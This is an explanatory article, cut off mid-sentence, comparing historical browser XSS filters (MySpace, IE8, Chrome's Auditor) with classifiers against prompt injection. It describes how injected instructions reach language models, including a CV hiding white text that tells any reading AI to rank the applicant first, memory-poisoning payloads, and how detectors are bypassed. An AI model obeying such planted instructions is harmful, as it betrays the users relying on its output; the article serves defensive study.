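# Filtering as a defence against injection: browser XSS filters and prompt-injection classifiers

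## How injected scripts and injected instructions work, and what a filter tries to do

Injection attacks target software that mixes text from strangers with text it acts on. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a web page to run a script as if it were the site's own. In prompt injection, an attacker gets an AI model to follow instructions that neither its developer nor its user gave. A filter tries to stop either attack by inspecting what enters or leaves a system and blocking or altering whatever it classifies as malicious. Websites and browsers used filters against XSS between 2005 and 2019, and makers of AI assistants now put them in front of language models. Both uses raise the question of whether filters can ever dependably stop attacks by recognising malicious text.

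### Cross-site scripting

A web page reaches the browser as one text in HTML, the language of web pages. Part of that text is words to display and part is markup, which can include scripts (small programs that the browser runs). Suppose a recipe site has a comment box. A visitor writes that the soup needs salt, and the site saves the comment and copies it into the page for later readers. Another visitor types a script that pops up a birthday greeting. If the site also copies that comment unchanged, every reader's browser finds a valid script in the page and runs it.

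An injected script is dangerous because it runs with the privileges of the page that contains it. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data, but they treat any script inside the recipe site's page as the recipe site's own. According to MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, such a script can read the session information in a user's cookies and send requests that appear to come from the user.

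The comment box is an example of stored XSS, in which the server saves the attacker's script and later sends it to other visitors. The saved script is a stored payload, a term that also covers malicious text in a mailbox, a document or an AI agent's memory. In reflected XSS, the server returns the script immediately to the browser that sent it. Suppose a site's search page repeats whatever the visitor searched for. An attacker builds a link with a script in place of the search term and persuades someone to click it. The victim's browser then sends the script to the server, which returns it in the results page.

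In DOM-based XSS, the page's own scripts take something an outsider can set, such as part of the web address, and write it unsafely into the page inside the browser. The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's working copy of the page. Amit Klein defined this type of XSS in 2005. Auger (2005), announcing *DOM Based Cross Site Scripting or XSS of the Third Kind*, described it as an attack on the user's browser that sends nothing malicious to the web server. A filter on the server would therefore have nothing malicious to inspect.

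The three types overlap. *Types of XSS*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, points out that their names combine two distinctions: whether the script comes from the current request or from storage, and whether the server's code or the browser-side code mishandles it. Either kind of code can mishandle a script from either source.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because developers instruct large language models in ordinary sentences. Developers were building translation tools, for example, by joining the user's text to a prewritten prompt as a single string. Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made the model abandon the translation and print something else. Willison then named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that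 he knew how to beat XSS but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this direct prompt injection. It calls an attack indirect when a third party alters a web page, document or other source that the model will take in, in which case the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on working products.

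A CV can carry an injected instruction, an example that *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) also uses. Suppose an employer asks an assistant to summarise each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and one applicant has added a line in white type on a white page asking any AI that reads the CV to rank the candidate first. A human reader doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it. The line stays in the recruitment folder as a stored payload until someone runs the summary, perhaps weeks later.

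A model can obey an instruction hidden in a CV because it processes the developer's prompt and the outside data together. According to *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), the application usually appends the outside data to the developer's prompt, sometimes with markers between the two, converts the whole string into tokens (short fragments of text) and sends them to the model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that all the tokens then pass through the same attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the others. Nothing built into that mechanism separates an instruction from a passage to summarise.

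Developers label some tokens as the user's words and others as the contents of a web page, and they train models to respect these labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly these labels affect a model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, the style of a passage outweighed its label. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words.

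One conversation about gardening is weak evidence, but the researchers report the same pattern in other models, and a larger test supports it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal states showed the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where they showed the most. Labels and training offer some protection. In another of the researchers' experiments, most of the models almost always ignored a plain command hidden in a web page, but an attacker can word the command differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters and role labels are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C takes the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

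### What a filter has to decide

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes forbidden inputs and lets everything else through. An allowlist lets through only permitted inputs. MITRE recommends allowlists and warns that a blocklist is likely to miss at least one bad input. With an allowlist, a form field that expects a colour can accept "red" and "blue" and reject "boat" along with any script. But someone has to describe the good inputs in advance, and nobody can do that for the sentences in a comment or a support ticket.

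Sanitisation removes or neutralises the dangerous parts of a text and keeps the rest. MITRE illustrates how this can go wrong with the heart that people type as `<3`. The less-than sign also opens HTML markup, so a cautious site might delete it, leaving only the 3. It is better to encode the character so that the browser displays it without treating it as markup. English has no special character that turns a sentence into a command, so there is nothing to encode.

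A prompt-injection filter has to judge whether a text contains injected instructions. It uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely the text is to contain them, and acts when the score is above a set threshold. Harmless text that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and an attack that scores below it is a false negative, or bypass.

Picture all the texts in a row, ordered by score. Most of the harmless ones stand at the low end and most of the attacks at the high end, with a stretch in between where they mix. The threshold is a cut across the row. Moving it up spares some harmless texts and lets through the attacks that stood beside them; moving it down catches those attacks and blocks their harmless neighbours. Jacob and colleagues measured the effect on PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta:

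| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

A better classifier narrows the range of scores shared by attacks and harmless texts but doesn't eliminate it. The best version of the researchers' own detector caught 94.8% of attacks when it flagged 1% of harmless texts, but 65.3% when it flagged 0.1% and 47.5% when it flagged 0.05%. These results somewhat overstate the detector's performance because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, which they regret in the paper.

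When attacks are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million texts, a detector that performs as that one did at the 1% setting would catch about 95 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. At the 0.05% setting, it would raise about 500 false alarms but miss more than half the attacks.

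False positives are more likely on long documents if the filter scores them in short windows and flags the whole document when any window crosses the threshold. With a false-positive rate *p* per window and *N* windows, the rate for a harmless document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that, for a 2,000-word document of 402 windows, a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. The true figure should be lower, because the formula treats windows as independent and errors in neighbouring passages are probably correlated. By the same formula, keeping the rate for the whole document to 1% would require a rate per window of about one in 40,000.

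False positives can also break legitimate tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a banking task in which a tool returned the message that a password had been updated. One widely used detector gave the message a score of 1.00, the top of the scale. A system that drops flagged text would therefore have failed a task with nothing malicious in it. Operators loosen their filters to avoid such failures, and in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, Eric Lawrence of Microsoft attributes some bypasses of browser filters to this caution.

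He also notes that attackers can tune an attack against a filter before they release it. An adaptive attack is one revised in response to the defence it faces. Most published tests use fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), for instance, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. Liu also used fixed attacks, so he calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds.

The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker achieves the goal. The two units can give very different rates. If an attacker tries 100 wordings against one scenario and one works, the rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by scenario. Studies also define the goal differently. Shire and Kim counted a success when the detector passed the text, whereas Ye and colleagues, in their web-page experiment, counted one only when the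 agent had uploaded the secret file.

### Boundary or layer

A filter that misses some attacks may still be worth having. How many misses are acceptable depends on what the rest of the system relies on it to do. Other parts of the system may rely on a security boundary to hold against a determined attacker, whereas a layer only makes attacks harder.

Microsoft distinguishes security boundaries from "defense-in-depth" features when it decides which Windows flaws get a security update. It defines a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The browser's same-origin policy is part of one such boundary. If someone finds a way to bypass a boundary, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. It makes no such commitment for defense-in-depth features, because they may have limits by design. One of these features randomizes the layout of a program's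 memory so that attackers cannot predict it, which slows them down but does not create a boundary. How a vendor treats bug reports is therefore a fair guide to whether it believes it has built a boundary or a defense-in-depth feature. Chromium's *XSS Auditor*, the documentation of a browser filter, classes bypasses as functional issues rather than security bugs.

Layered defences multiply their protection only if they fail independently. If a filter misses one attack in ten and the model behind it follows one injected instruction in ten, one attack in a hundred succeeds, provided the failures are unrelated. NIST accepts detection as a supplementary layer, but cautions that detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Adaptive attackers search for these shared failures, so the combined protection may be weaker than the multiplication suggests.

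### Why storage matters

In reflected XSS, the victim's request contains the script, and the server returns it in the page. A browser can therefore compare the request with the page and treat a match as suspicious, without having to decide whether the script is malicious. Chromium's filter worked this way, and its documentation lists stored and DOM-based XSS as out of scope.

A filter that compares the request with the returned page cannot catch a stored script, because the script is not in the reader's request. Suppose an attacker posts a comment containing a script on Monday, and a reader opens the page on Friday. The reader's request contains only the page's address, and the script comes from the site's own database, alongside scripts that the site put there on purpose. A filter could inspect the comment when it is posted, but it may be unclear then where the text will appear, and a string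 that is harmless in one part of a page can be dangerous in another.

The CV works the same way. The applicant submitted it before the employer asked for a summary, and the employer's request is innocent. A filter can compare the document with that request and look for instructions the user did not give. This is hard because plenty of honest text also contains instructions, such as a request for a refund in a support ticket or for a reply by noon in a colleague's email. Liu tried two general-purpose models as judges, and they did worse than the best dedicated detectors.

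One stored payload can also affect every reader who opens the page or every assistant that retrieves the file. Greshake and colleagues describe a compromised model copying the injected text into its long-term memory. In later sessions, the system retrieves the text and treats it as its own notes.

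## Two early blocklists: MySpace's profile filter and Internet Explorer's XSS Filter

### MySpace, October 2005

MySpace was the world's most popular social network in 2005, with 32 million members. Members could add their own HTML to their profile pages, and the site stored it and served it to anyone who visited. MySpace tried to keep scripts out with a blocklist on its servers. Livshits and Cui report in *Spectator* that the blocklist worked fairly well on correctly written JavaScript but let through some malformed JavaScript that browsers would still run.

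MySpace's filter removed certain sequences of characters, including a word that tells the browser to treat what follows as JavaScript. The filter missed this word if a stray character split it, but Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari ignored the stray character and ran the script. Browser makers tolerated such errors because many web pages contained mistakes and users expected to see those pages anyway.

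The filter failed because it and the browser parsed the same text differently. To prevent this with a blocklist, MySpace would have had to know how every browser its members might use repaired faulty markup, including browsers not yet released. An allowlist of permitted markup would have needed less guesswork because it would have rejected unfamiliar text by default.

A 19-year-old from Los Angeles who went by the name Samy got a script past the filter and saved it in his own profile just after midnight on 4 October. When a logged-in member opened that profile, the member's browser ran the script without any further click, as part of MySpace's own page and with the member's privileges. The script sent background requests to MySpace that added Samy to the member's friends and wrote a line in the member's profile calling Samy a hero. It then copied its own text from the page into the member's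 profile, where it would run for that member's visitors.

In an interview quoted in Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005), Samy said he had 200 friend requests after eight hours, 2,000 a few hours later, and 200,000 a few hours after that. He then went out for food, and when he got home the number had reached a million. Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, also puts the total at over a million profiles, about 3% of the membership. MySpace had to shut the site down to remove the script and repair the flaw, and Livshits and Cui report that it was still having trouble serving pages at normal speed two days after the attack.

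Grossman compares these first 24 hours with those of earlier worms, programs that copy themselves from victim to victim. Code Red infected 359,000 computers in 2001 and Blaster 336,000 in 2003. The comparison overstates the harm the Samy worm did, because altering a profile is much less harmful than infecting a computer. Grossman also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since his company sold website security. More usefully, he explains why the Samy worm spread so fast. Code Red and Blaster tried network addresses mostly at random, so many attempts reached nothing and the traffic clogged the networks they depended on. A script stored on a popular page doesn't need to search for victims, because every visitor arrives with a working browser.

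The same arrangement made the worm easy to stop. Every copy was on MySpace's servers, so taking the site offline stopped the spread, and one fix to the filter protected every member.

Other sites had similar trouble. The Yamanner worm spread through Yahoo's webmail by sending itself to everyone in a victim's address book, and reached close to 200,000 users. Livshits and Cui doubted that better filter patterns would stop such worms, because JavaScript is easy to disguise and many worms found by then were disguised. A filter strict enough to catch them might also lock people out of their own data.

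Their alternative, Spectator, tracks how uploads spread instead of checking what a script looks like. It attaches an invisible tag to every upload that contains HTML and records which tagged page each new upload came from. When a chain of copies has passed through more than a set number of internet addresses, Spectator blocks further uploads in that chain. This can catch a disguised worm, though only after the worm has infected several people. Spectator would miss a stored script that stole data without copying itself, because there would be no chain to detect.

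### How Internet Explorer's filter worked

MySpace could repair its own filter, but users of other sites had to wait for each owner to fix their site. By 2008 a public archive, XSSed.com, listed tens of thousands of reflected XSS flaws across the web. In July of that year David Ross, the Microsoft security engineer who created the XSS Filter, announced in *IE8 Security Part IV* that Internet Explorer 8 would protect its users even on sites with such flaws.

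He set out the design the following month in Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation*. The filter had to be compatible with existing sites, doing little or no damage to harmless pages. It had to be secure, meaning that an attacker should not generally be able to get a blocked attack through by modifying it. It also had to be fast, because users prefer a fast browser to a safer one.

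The goals ruled out several simple designs. Stripping all punctuation from requests would stop many attacks but disrupt ordinary use. Changing requests before they left the browser could leave corrupted data on the server. Ross also rejected blocking whole pages and asking users questions they couldn't answer.

The filter worked in five steps:

1. It selected the page loads worth checking. These were loads that could run a script and in which the user arrived from another site, or from an unknown source such as a saved favourite.
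2. It scanned the request. The filter decoded the web address and any submitted form data, then compared them with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One pattern, for example, matched markup that loads a script from another address.
3. It built a signature from each match. The signature was a new regular expression that kept the letters, digits and other characters essential to the suspected attack. In place of each remaining character it accepted any run of up to ten characters.
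4. It searched the response for the signature. If the request had produced no signatures, the filter skipped this step and the page loaded unchanged.
5. It altered whatever matched. The filter replaced a chosen character with a `#`, for instance the "r" in a script tag, so that the browser no longer recognised the tag. Microsoft called this neutering. The rest of the page loaded as usual, with a notice to the user.

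On the recipe site's search page, a search for leek soup matches no pattern in step 2, so the filter does nothing further. If a link from another site puts a script in place of the search term, step 2 produces a signature. The filter then disables the script if the site sends it back unchanged, but leaves the page alone if the site encodes the term correctly, because the signature doesn't match the resulting harmless text. Step 3 uses loose matching because many servers drop or translate some characters when they repeat a request, and a search for the exact text would miss the result.

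The second step is a blocklist, like MySpace's. Steps 3 and 4 add a test that MySpace could not apply, because a server that receives a new profile has no earlier request to compare it with. The test also saved time because signatures were rare in everyday browsing, according to Microsoft, so the browser seldom had to search a whole page.

One reader of the July announcement asked why Microsoft altered pages instead of blocking suspicious requests. Someone replying from Microsoft's side said the reason was compatibility. A mistaken alteration would probably leave the page usable, so the filter could use more aggressive patterns and catch more attacks. A later commenter still favoured blocking, because rewriting content had made new attacks possible in every filter they knew.

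Ross had considered that danger, and his announcement warned that the filter must not create new attacks. He gave the example of a filter that an attacker could trick into disabling a script's closing tag. In his August account, he explained that replacing a quotation mark would be dangerous because an attacker could use the replacement to let quoted text escape its quotation marks.

### What Microsoft expected of it

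Microsoft presented the filter as an extra layer of defence. Ross wrote that it "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea", and Microsoft's *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter* describes its purpose as defence in depth. Ross listed situations that the filter did not cover, including pages that placed a visitor's text directly inside an existing script and pages with several injection points close together. He conceded that real sites had these problems, but said that Microsoft would not sacrifice compatibility to solve them.

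Microsoft's *XSSFilter in Internet Explorer 8.0* (2008) promised users protection from the vast majority of real-world XSS attacks. The same post excluded stored and DOM-based XSS, which it described as less common. The Samy worm used stored XSS, so the filter would not have stopped it.

Amit Klein, who had defined DOM-based XSS in 2005, reviewed the design at Ross's invitation. He had no copy of the filter, so he questioned Ross about it, proposing attacks and revising them after each answer. In *Ruminations on Microsoft's IE8 XSS Filter*, Klein defended the decision to leave out stored and DOM-based XSS, writing that covering them would have taken a completely different architecture. He worried more that the name "XSS Filter" would lead people with less technical knowledge to expect protection from every kind of XSS.

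Klein argued that the filter made attacks harder because an attacker now needed both a flaw in a website and a gap in the filter that lined up with it, a match he thought would probably be unlikely. This is persuasive for attacks written without the filter in mind. But anyone could install Internet Explorer 8 and try variations until one passed, and that gap might then work on many vulnerable sites.

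Klein was also concerned that a malicious site could load another site in a frame (a window within a page) and word the address so that the filter switched off some of the framed site's own scripts. Ross replied that Internet Explorer already had a setting that let one site disable scripts in a framed page, and Klein accepted that this was nothing new. However, the filter's ability to disable legitimate code later caused some of its worst problems.

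### Gaps between the filter and the browser

Outside researchers found omissions in the filter while the browser was still in testing. In one case, the filter treated two HTML attributes (settings written inside a tag) differently even though they did the same job. Ross (2009), in *XSS Filter Improvements in IE8 RC1*, credits the researcher Gareth Heyes with the discovery and reports that the filter would now treat the two the same way. Blocklists routinely need such fixes because they have to list every construct that can run a script, and HTML has many, some of them obscure.

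In the spring of 2010, Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010) made a deeper criticism of Internet Explorer's filter in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*. They had a stake in the comparison because they had designed a competing filter, Chrome's XSS Auditor, but they backed their criticism with working attacks. They argued that Internet Explorer's filter failed because of its position in the browser. It inspected the page as raw text before the parser (the part of the browser that interprets HTML) had processed it, so it had to predict what the parser would do, which it did with regular expressions.

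One bad prediction concerned character encodings, the rules by which a browser turns bytes into letters. The filter did not decode UTF-7, an old encoding in which a script looks like a meaningless run of letters and symbols, but the browser decoded it and ran the script. An attacker could also make Internet Explorer apply UTF-7 to any page that did not declare an encoding, so the filter gave little protection to such sites. Ross had written in August 2008 that the filter made no special provision for encodings of this kind and that Microsoft was preparing other restrictions on their use. Microsoft therefore knew of the gap before it released the browser, but Bates and colleagues could still exploit it.

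The filter also wrongly predicted that harmless text would run. The parser treats anything inside an editing box on a page as plain text, even if it looks like a script, but the filter still flagged it. Ordinary sites produce many such matches when people move from one of their pages to another, since a page often repeats what the user has just submitted. Microsoft therefore added the exemption in step 1, which made the filter ignore requests that came from the same site.

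Bates and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit the exemption. The first request injects an ordinary link that covers the whole page and contains no script. When the user clicks anywhere, the browser follows the link and sends a second request, which carries the script. The filter doesn't inspect this request because it comes from the vulnerable site itself. The attack requires one extra click from the victim. Microsoft had accepted more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, and an attacker could cause a false negative deliberately by making the request come from the site itself.

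A more exact simulation of the parser would not have solved the problem. The researchers bypassed two other browser filters, NoScript and noXSS, by exploiting small differences between how the filter and the browser interpreted a page. NoXSS contained an entire JavaScript parser for accuracy, but it still misinterpreted one way of encoding a link, and it slowed page loading by 14%. The researchers put their own filter after the browser's parser because no other program is certain to interpret a page exactly as the browser does.

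They also proposed a stricter standard for judging a filter, arguing that it is more useful to ask which vulnerabilities it covers completely than to count the attacks it stops. If a filter stops nine ways of exploiting a flaw but not a tenth, a capable attacker will use the tenth, and the site is as exposed as before. By that standard, Internet Explorer's filter did not dependably protect a site that failed to declare its encoding, however many crude attacks it stopped.

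### Attacks that needed the filter

A bypass leaves a vulnerable site as vulnerable as it would be without the filter. Some faults in Internet Explorer's filter were worse, because they exposed sites that had no XSS flaw.

The simplest abuse was to trigger a false positive deliberately. A filter that compares a request with a response cannot determine whether the server copied text from the request or the text was already in the page. An attacker could therefore put a copy of a site's own script into a link to that site. The filter would find the same text in both places, treat the script as an injection and disable it, along with any security check the script performed.

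Bates and colleagues demonstrated this on Facebook, which displayed small applications from outside developers and used a style sheet (the rules for a page's appearance) to confine each one to a rectangle. Internet Explorer's filter inspected style sheets because the browser allowed scripts inside them. The researchers provoked a false positive that disabled the confining rules, so an application could cover the page with a convincing imitation of the login form, at Facebook's real address. They also describe using the technique to disable scripts that prevented other sites from framing a page. Sites used those scripts against clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a framed page and tricks the user into clicking on it.

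Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay went further and used the filter to run their own scripts on properly written sites. Their main discovery involved text inside an HTML attribute. Suppose a site lets members choose a motto and puts it, correctly encoded, in a quoted attribute, so the browser reads the whole motto as data. An attacker saves a specially prepared motto and gets someone to follow a link to the page. The link contains text that triggers the filter, which then changes a character in the markup around the motto. The browser now divides the text differently and treats part of the motto as a script.

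The attack used a stored payload, although the filter was built for reflected XSS. The site had neutralised the payload, but the filter made it active again. NIST's *CVE-2009-4074 Detail*, the entry for the flaw in a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw as a way to attack sites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities".

A second fault involved a site's own scripts. If the filter disabled a script's opening tag, the browser read the code that followed as HTML instead of JavaScript. A visitor's text that the site had safely quoted for use inside the script could then take effect as markup. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* names Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, among the sites that the researchers' techniques could compromise. In Dark Reading's *IE 8 Security Features Could Be Turned Against Users, Researchers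 Say*, Lindsay remarked on the irony of using a security filter to attack "sites that take security seriously".

Ross had warned in 2008 against both kinds of mistake, changing where quoted text starts or ends and disabling a script's tags. Microsoft's engineers had chosen the replacement characters with that warning in mind, but they still missed cases, because the effect of changing a character depends on the text around it and the filter had to work on pages they had never seen.

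### Microsoft's repairs

Vela Nava and Lindsay reported the main flaw to Microsoft in the autumn of 2009, and the press covered it in November without the technical details. According to TechSpot's *Security feature in IE8 exposes sites to XSS attacks*, Microsoft said it was investigating and had no reports of attacks. In a bulletin of 21 January, Microsoft (2010) released a fix that stopped the filter from wrongly disabling HTML attributes. It rated the flaw as moderate on desktop versions of Windows and still knew of no attacks using it.

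The researchers presented their work at the Black Hat Europe conference in April. Ross (2010) responded in *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter* that Microsoft had taken further steps in March and planned to deal with the script-tag fault in June. He added that real examples of sites exposed to this second fault had been hard to find. Lindsay agreed in a comment under Slashdot's *IE8's XSS Filter Exposes Sites To XSS Attacks* (2010), where he corrected the site's summary, which had said that the researchers insisted holes remained. He wrote that the January update had removed the main vulnerability, as far as the researchers knew, and that the remaining case was very rare.

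Ross argued that a filter's protection against a large class of attacks usually outweighed the risk from its vulnerabilities. Bates and colleagues took a similar view of filters in general, and recommended that every browser include one as a second line of defence. But the filter mainly benefited users of badly written sites. A site that already encoded its output correctly gained little from the filter and took on a risk it could not control. Google, YouTube and Blogger therefore switched the filter off for their pages, using a browser instruction that Microsoft had provided.

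The organisers of the Pwnie Awards, which honour successes and mock failures in computer security, were harsher. They noted that the filter had enabled XSS on otherwise secure sites for nearly a year after its release. Internet Explorer 8 came out in March 2009, and the fix followed about ten months later, in January 2010.

Microsoft could also block the entire page when it detected an attack. Microsoft's *Creating XSS* explains that engineers could choose this response for any individual pattern whose alterations proved unsafe. A blocked page has no remaining text whose meaning could change. But blocking was one of the options that Ross had declared unacceptable in 2008, because every false positive would prevent the user from seeing a page.

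Blocking also creates a security risk, which Eric Lawrence describes in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*. An attacker can load another site's page in a frame, put a guess about the page's contents into the address, and see whether the filter blocks the page. If it does, the guess was right, and the attacker has learned something that the same-origin policy should have kept private. Lawrence regards this as a weakness of even the best filters, because it results from comparing the address with the page's contents.

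### Removal from Edge

Microsoft carried the filter over into Edge, Internet Explorer's successor, and removed it in the Windows update of October 2018. A programming error prompted the removal. The previous update, in April, had changed how Edge downloaded pages and accidentally reversed the test in step 1. The filter began to inspect requests from within the same site, which Microsoft had exempted because they caused so many false positives, and to skip the requests from other sites that it was supposed to check. While dealing with the many bug reports that followed, the team concluded that the filter had long been "on the wrong side of the cost/benefit equation" and decided to remove it rather than repair it.

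Lawrence puts much of the blame on timing. Attackers tune an attack before they release it, whereas defenders learn of the bypass afterwards, write a fix and wait for the next browser version to reach users. Chrome's releases came every six weeks, while Internet Explorer's took at least a few months in the filter's early years. A bypass therefore stayed usable for a long time, even when Microsoft knew how to close it. For example, Ross discussed the script-tag fault publicly in April 2010 and promised the fix for June.

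This argument applies most strongly to software on users' own machines. MySpace could correct its filter on its own servers, which gave every member the new version at once. Faster updates shorten the period in which a known bypass works, but attackers can still use a new bypass before it is fixed. The Samy worm altered a million profiles before MySpace could respond.

The filter also took a lot of work to maintain. Each signature was a regular expression that the browser composed on the spot, and in the worst cases evaluating one took several seconds of processor time, so engineers had to keep adjusting the patterns for speed as well as security. By Lawrence's count, a browser filter could help with only one of four classes of XSS. He recommended that sites use browser features that restrict what scripts can do, such as Content Security Policy, which did not exist when Ross designed the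 filter.

His account gives no figures for attacks stopped or pages broken, so the verdict on costs and benefits rests on the team's judgement. The benefit would have been hard to measure anyway, because users complain when a filter breaks a page but have no reason to report an attack it quietly prevented. After the removal, Edge had no XSS filter, like Firefox, which had never shipped one.

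## Chrome's XSS Auditor, 2010 to 2019

Bates, Barth and Jackson built the XSS Auditor to avoid the faults they had found in Internet Explorer's filter. They wrote it for WebKit, the open-source software that displayed pages in both Safari and Chrome, and Google turned it on by default in Chrome 4 in 2010. Like Internet Explorer's filter, the Auditor looked for scripts that appeared in both the request and the returned page. But it ran after the browser parsed the page instead of before, and checked each script just before it went to the JavaScript engine to be run.

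### How the Auditor worked

The design that Bates and colleagues published had five steps:

1. The browser parsed the page. It turned the bytes into characters, split the characters into tags and text, and arranged these in the DOM, its working copy of the page.
2. The Auditor intercepted anything that was about to run as a script. This included scripts written in the page, scripts loaded from other addresses, links containing JavaScript, and event handlers (code that runs when, for example, the user clicks on something).
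3. It decoded the request. It reversed the usual encodings of web addresses and form data, and it ignored characters that servers often add or change, such as backslashes and accented letters.
4. It searched the decoded request for the script.
5. If it found a match, it withheld the script from the JavaScript engine. The rest of the page loaded as usual.

Suppose a link to the recipe site's search page contains a script in place of the search term. If the site repeats the script unchanged, the parser recognises it as a script, and the Auditor finds the same script in the request and stops it from running. If the site encodes the search term correctly, the parser treats it as text to display, so the Auditor has no script to check.

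This order removed the mismatch between the filter's reading of a page and the browser's, because the Auditor used the parser's result instead of predicting it. If a page used an unusual character encoding, the Auditor received the script after the browser had decoded it. Script-like text in an editing box caused no false alarm, because the parser never passed it on as a script.

Blocking a script was also safer than Internet Explorer's method of changing characters in the page. The Auditor acted after the browser had separated code from text, so it could not turn a visitor's quoted text into code.

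Microsoft's filter exempted requests from within the same site, and attackers could exploit this exemption. The Auditor's better accuracy let Chrome do without it. According to Chromium, the Auditor checked same-site requests despite a higher risk of false positives. Lawrence acknowledges in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* that the Auditor's position in the browser made it significantly faster and more accurate than Microsoft's filter.

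The Auditor still had to estimate how a server changed a request before repeating it, because a browser cannot see those changes. Steps 3 and 4 therefore worked only if the designers had anticipated every change the server made. They allowed for two common ones, the backslashes that the PHP programming language could add automatically and the conversion of accented letters to a standard form. They left out servers that transformed text in more elaborate ways, and pages where an attacker could inject text in several places at once.

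### The first evaluation

To estimate how many real flaws the Auditor covered, Bates and colleagues randomly selected 330 published flaws from the XSSed.com archive. They discarded 76 whose pages no longer responded, 87 that the sites had repaired and 22 that were not XSS. For 96.5% of the remaining 145, all reflected XSS, the filter's design covered every way of injecting a script through the flaw. In the other 3.5%, the site placed the visitor's text directly inside an existing script.

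The 96.5% figure describes the filter's intended coverage. The researchers did not attack the 145 sites and count how many attacks got through. They noted two biases in the sample. Contributors to the archive often used automated scanners, which find easy flaws, and the researchers had excluded flaws that sites had already repaired.

They found no measurable slowdown in standard tests of page loading and JavaScript speed. However, Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019) reports that Google switched the Auditor off soon after its launch, apparently because it caused performance problems in certain cases, and later turned it back on by default.

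The researchers looked for false positives by releasing the filter in test versions of the browsers and waiting for bug reports. One early version broke Facebook's chat, which loaded a script from an address given in the request. This would normally be an XSS flaw, but Facebook's server checked that the address belonged to Facebook. The researchers fixed the problem by excluding flaws of that type from the filter's scope. None of the 145 had been of that type.

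The Auditor still produced some false positives after its launch. In 2012 a developer complained in Chromium's *Refused to execute a JavaScript script* that it was interfering with a page for previewing posts. The page sent the user's draft to the server and showed it again, so the same content legitimately appeared in both the request and the response.

Bates and colleagues had "low assurance" that no false negatives remained. They expected outsiders to find more, but thought these would be programming mistakes that Google could correct through automatic updates. In the launch announcement, Chromium's developers admitted that they already knew of a few bypasses, and they thanked Eduardo Vela Nava, one of the two researchers who had attacked Internet Explorer's filter, for his help. A year and a half later, Barth (2011), in *[meta] XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives*, reported that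 the Auditor had very few false positives but a number of false negatives. He proposed closing the gaps within its existing scope before extending it to other types of flaw.

The designers saw the filter as a second line of defence and warned web developers not to rely on it as their sites' main protection.

### Stored scripts were out of scope

The Auditor never covered stored XSS, because a stored script does not appear in the reader's request. Its record therefore does not show whether a filter can detect stored payloads.

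An early bug report illustrates the limitation. A user who ran a personal wiki had put a script in one of its pages. When he saved the page, the server immediately displayed the new version, and the Auditor blocked the script because his request had contained it. Later visitors' requests didn't contain the script, so it ran for them.

He reported the block as a false positive, but the researchers found that his wiki software did have an XSS flaw. The wiki accepted edits without checking that the user had meant to make them, so another site could have submitted a malicious script in his name. The Auditor could not protect anyone who opened the edited page afterwards.

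Bates and colleagues also considered filters that let an injected script run but try to stop it from sending private data to the attacker. They concluded that these would fail against stored XSS too. A site with a stored XSS flaw necessarily lets an attacker save content on it, so the script can save the stolen data there for the attacker to collect later.

### Automatic bypasses for DOM-based flaws

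*Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (Stock, Lekies and colleagues, 2014) tested the Auditor against DOM-based XSS. This type was also outside the Auditor's scope, but the Auditor was still the most advanced widely used filter that could stop any of it.

The researchers used a modified browser that followed untrusted text through each page to collect 1,602 real flaws on 958 domains. They then wrote software that generated attacks suited to where the text ended up and to a weakness in the Auditor. The attacks bypassed the filter for 73% of the flaws and on 81% of the domains. The rate for domains can be higher because one bypass is enough to compromise a domain with several flaws.

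The study traced the bypasses to assumptions in the Auditor's design:

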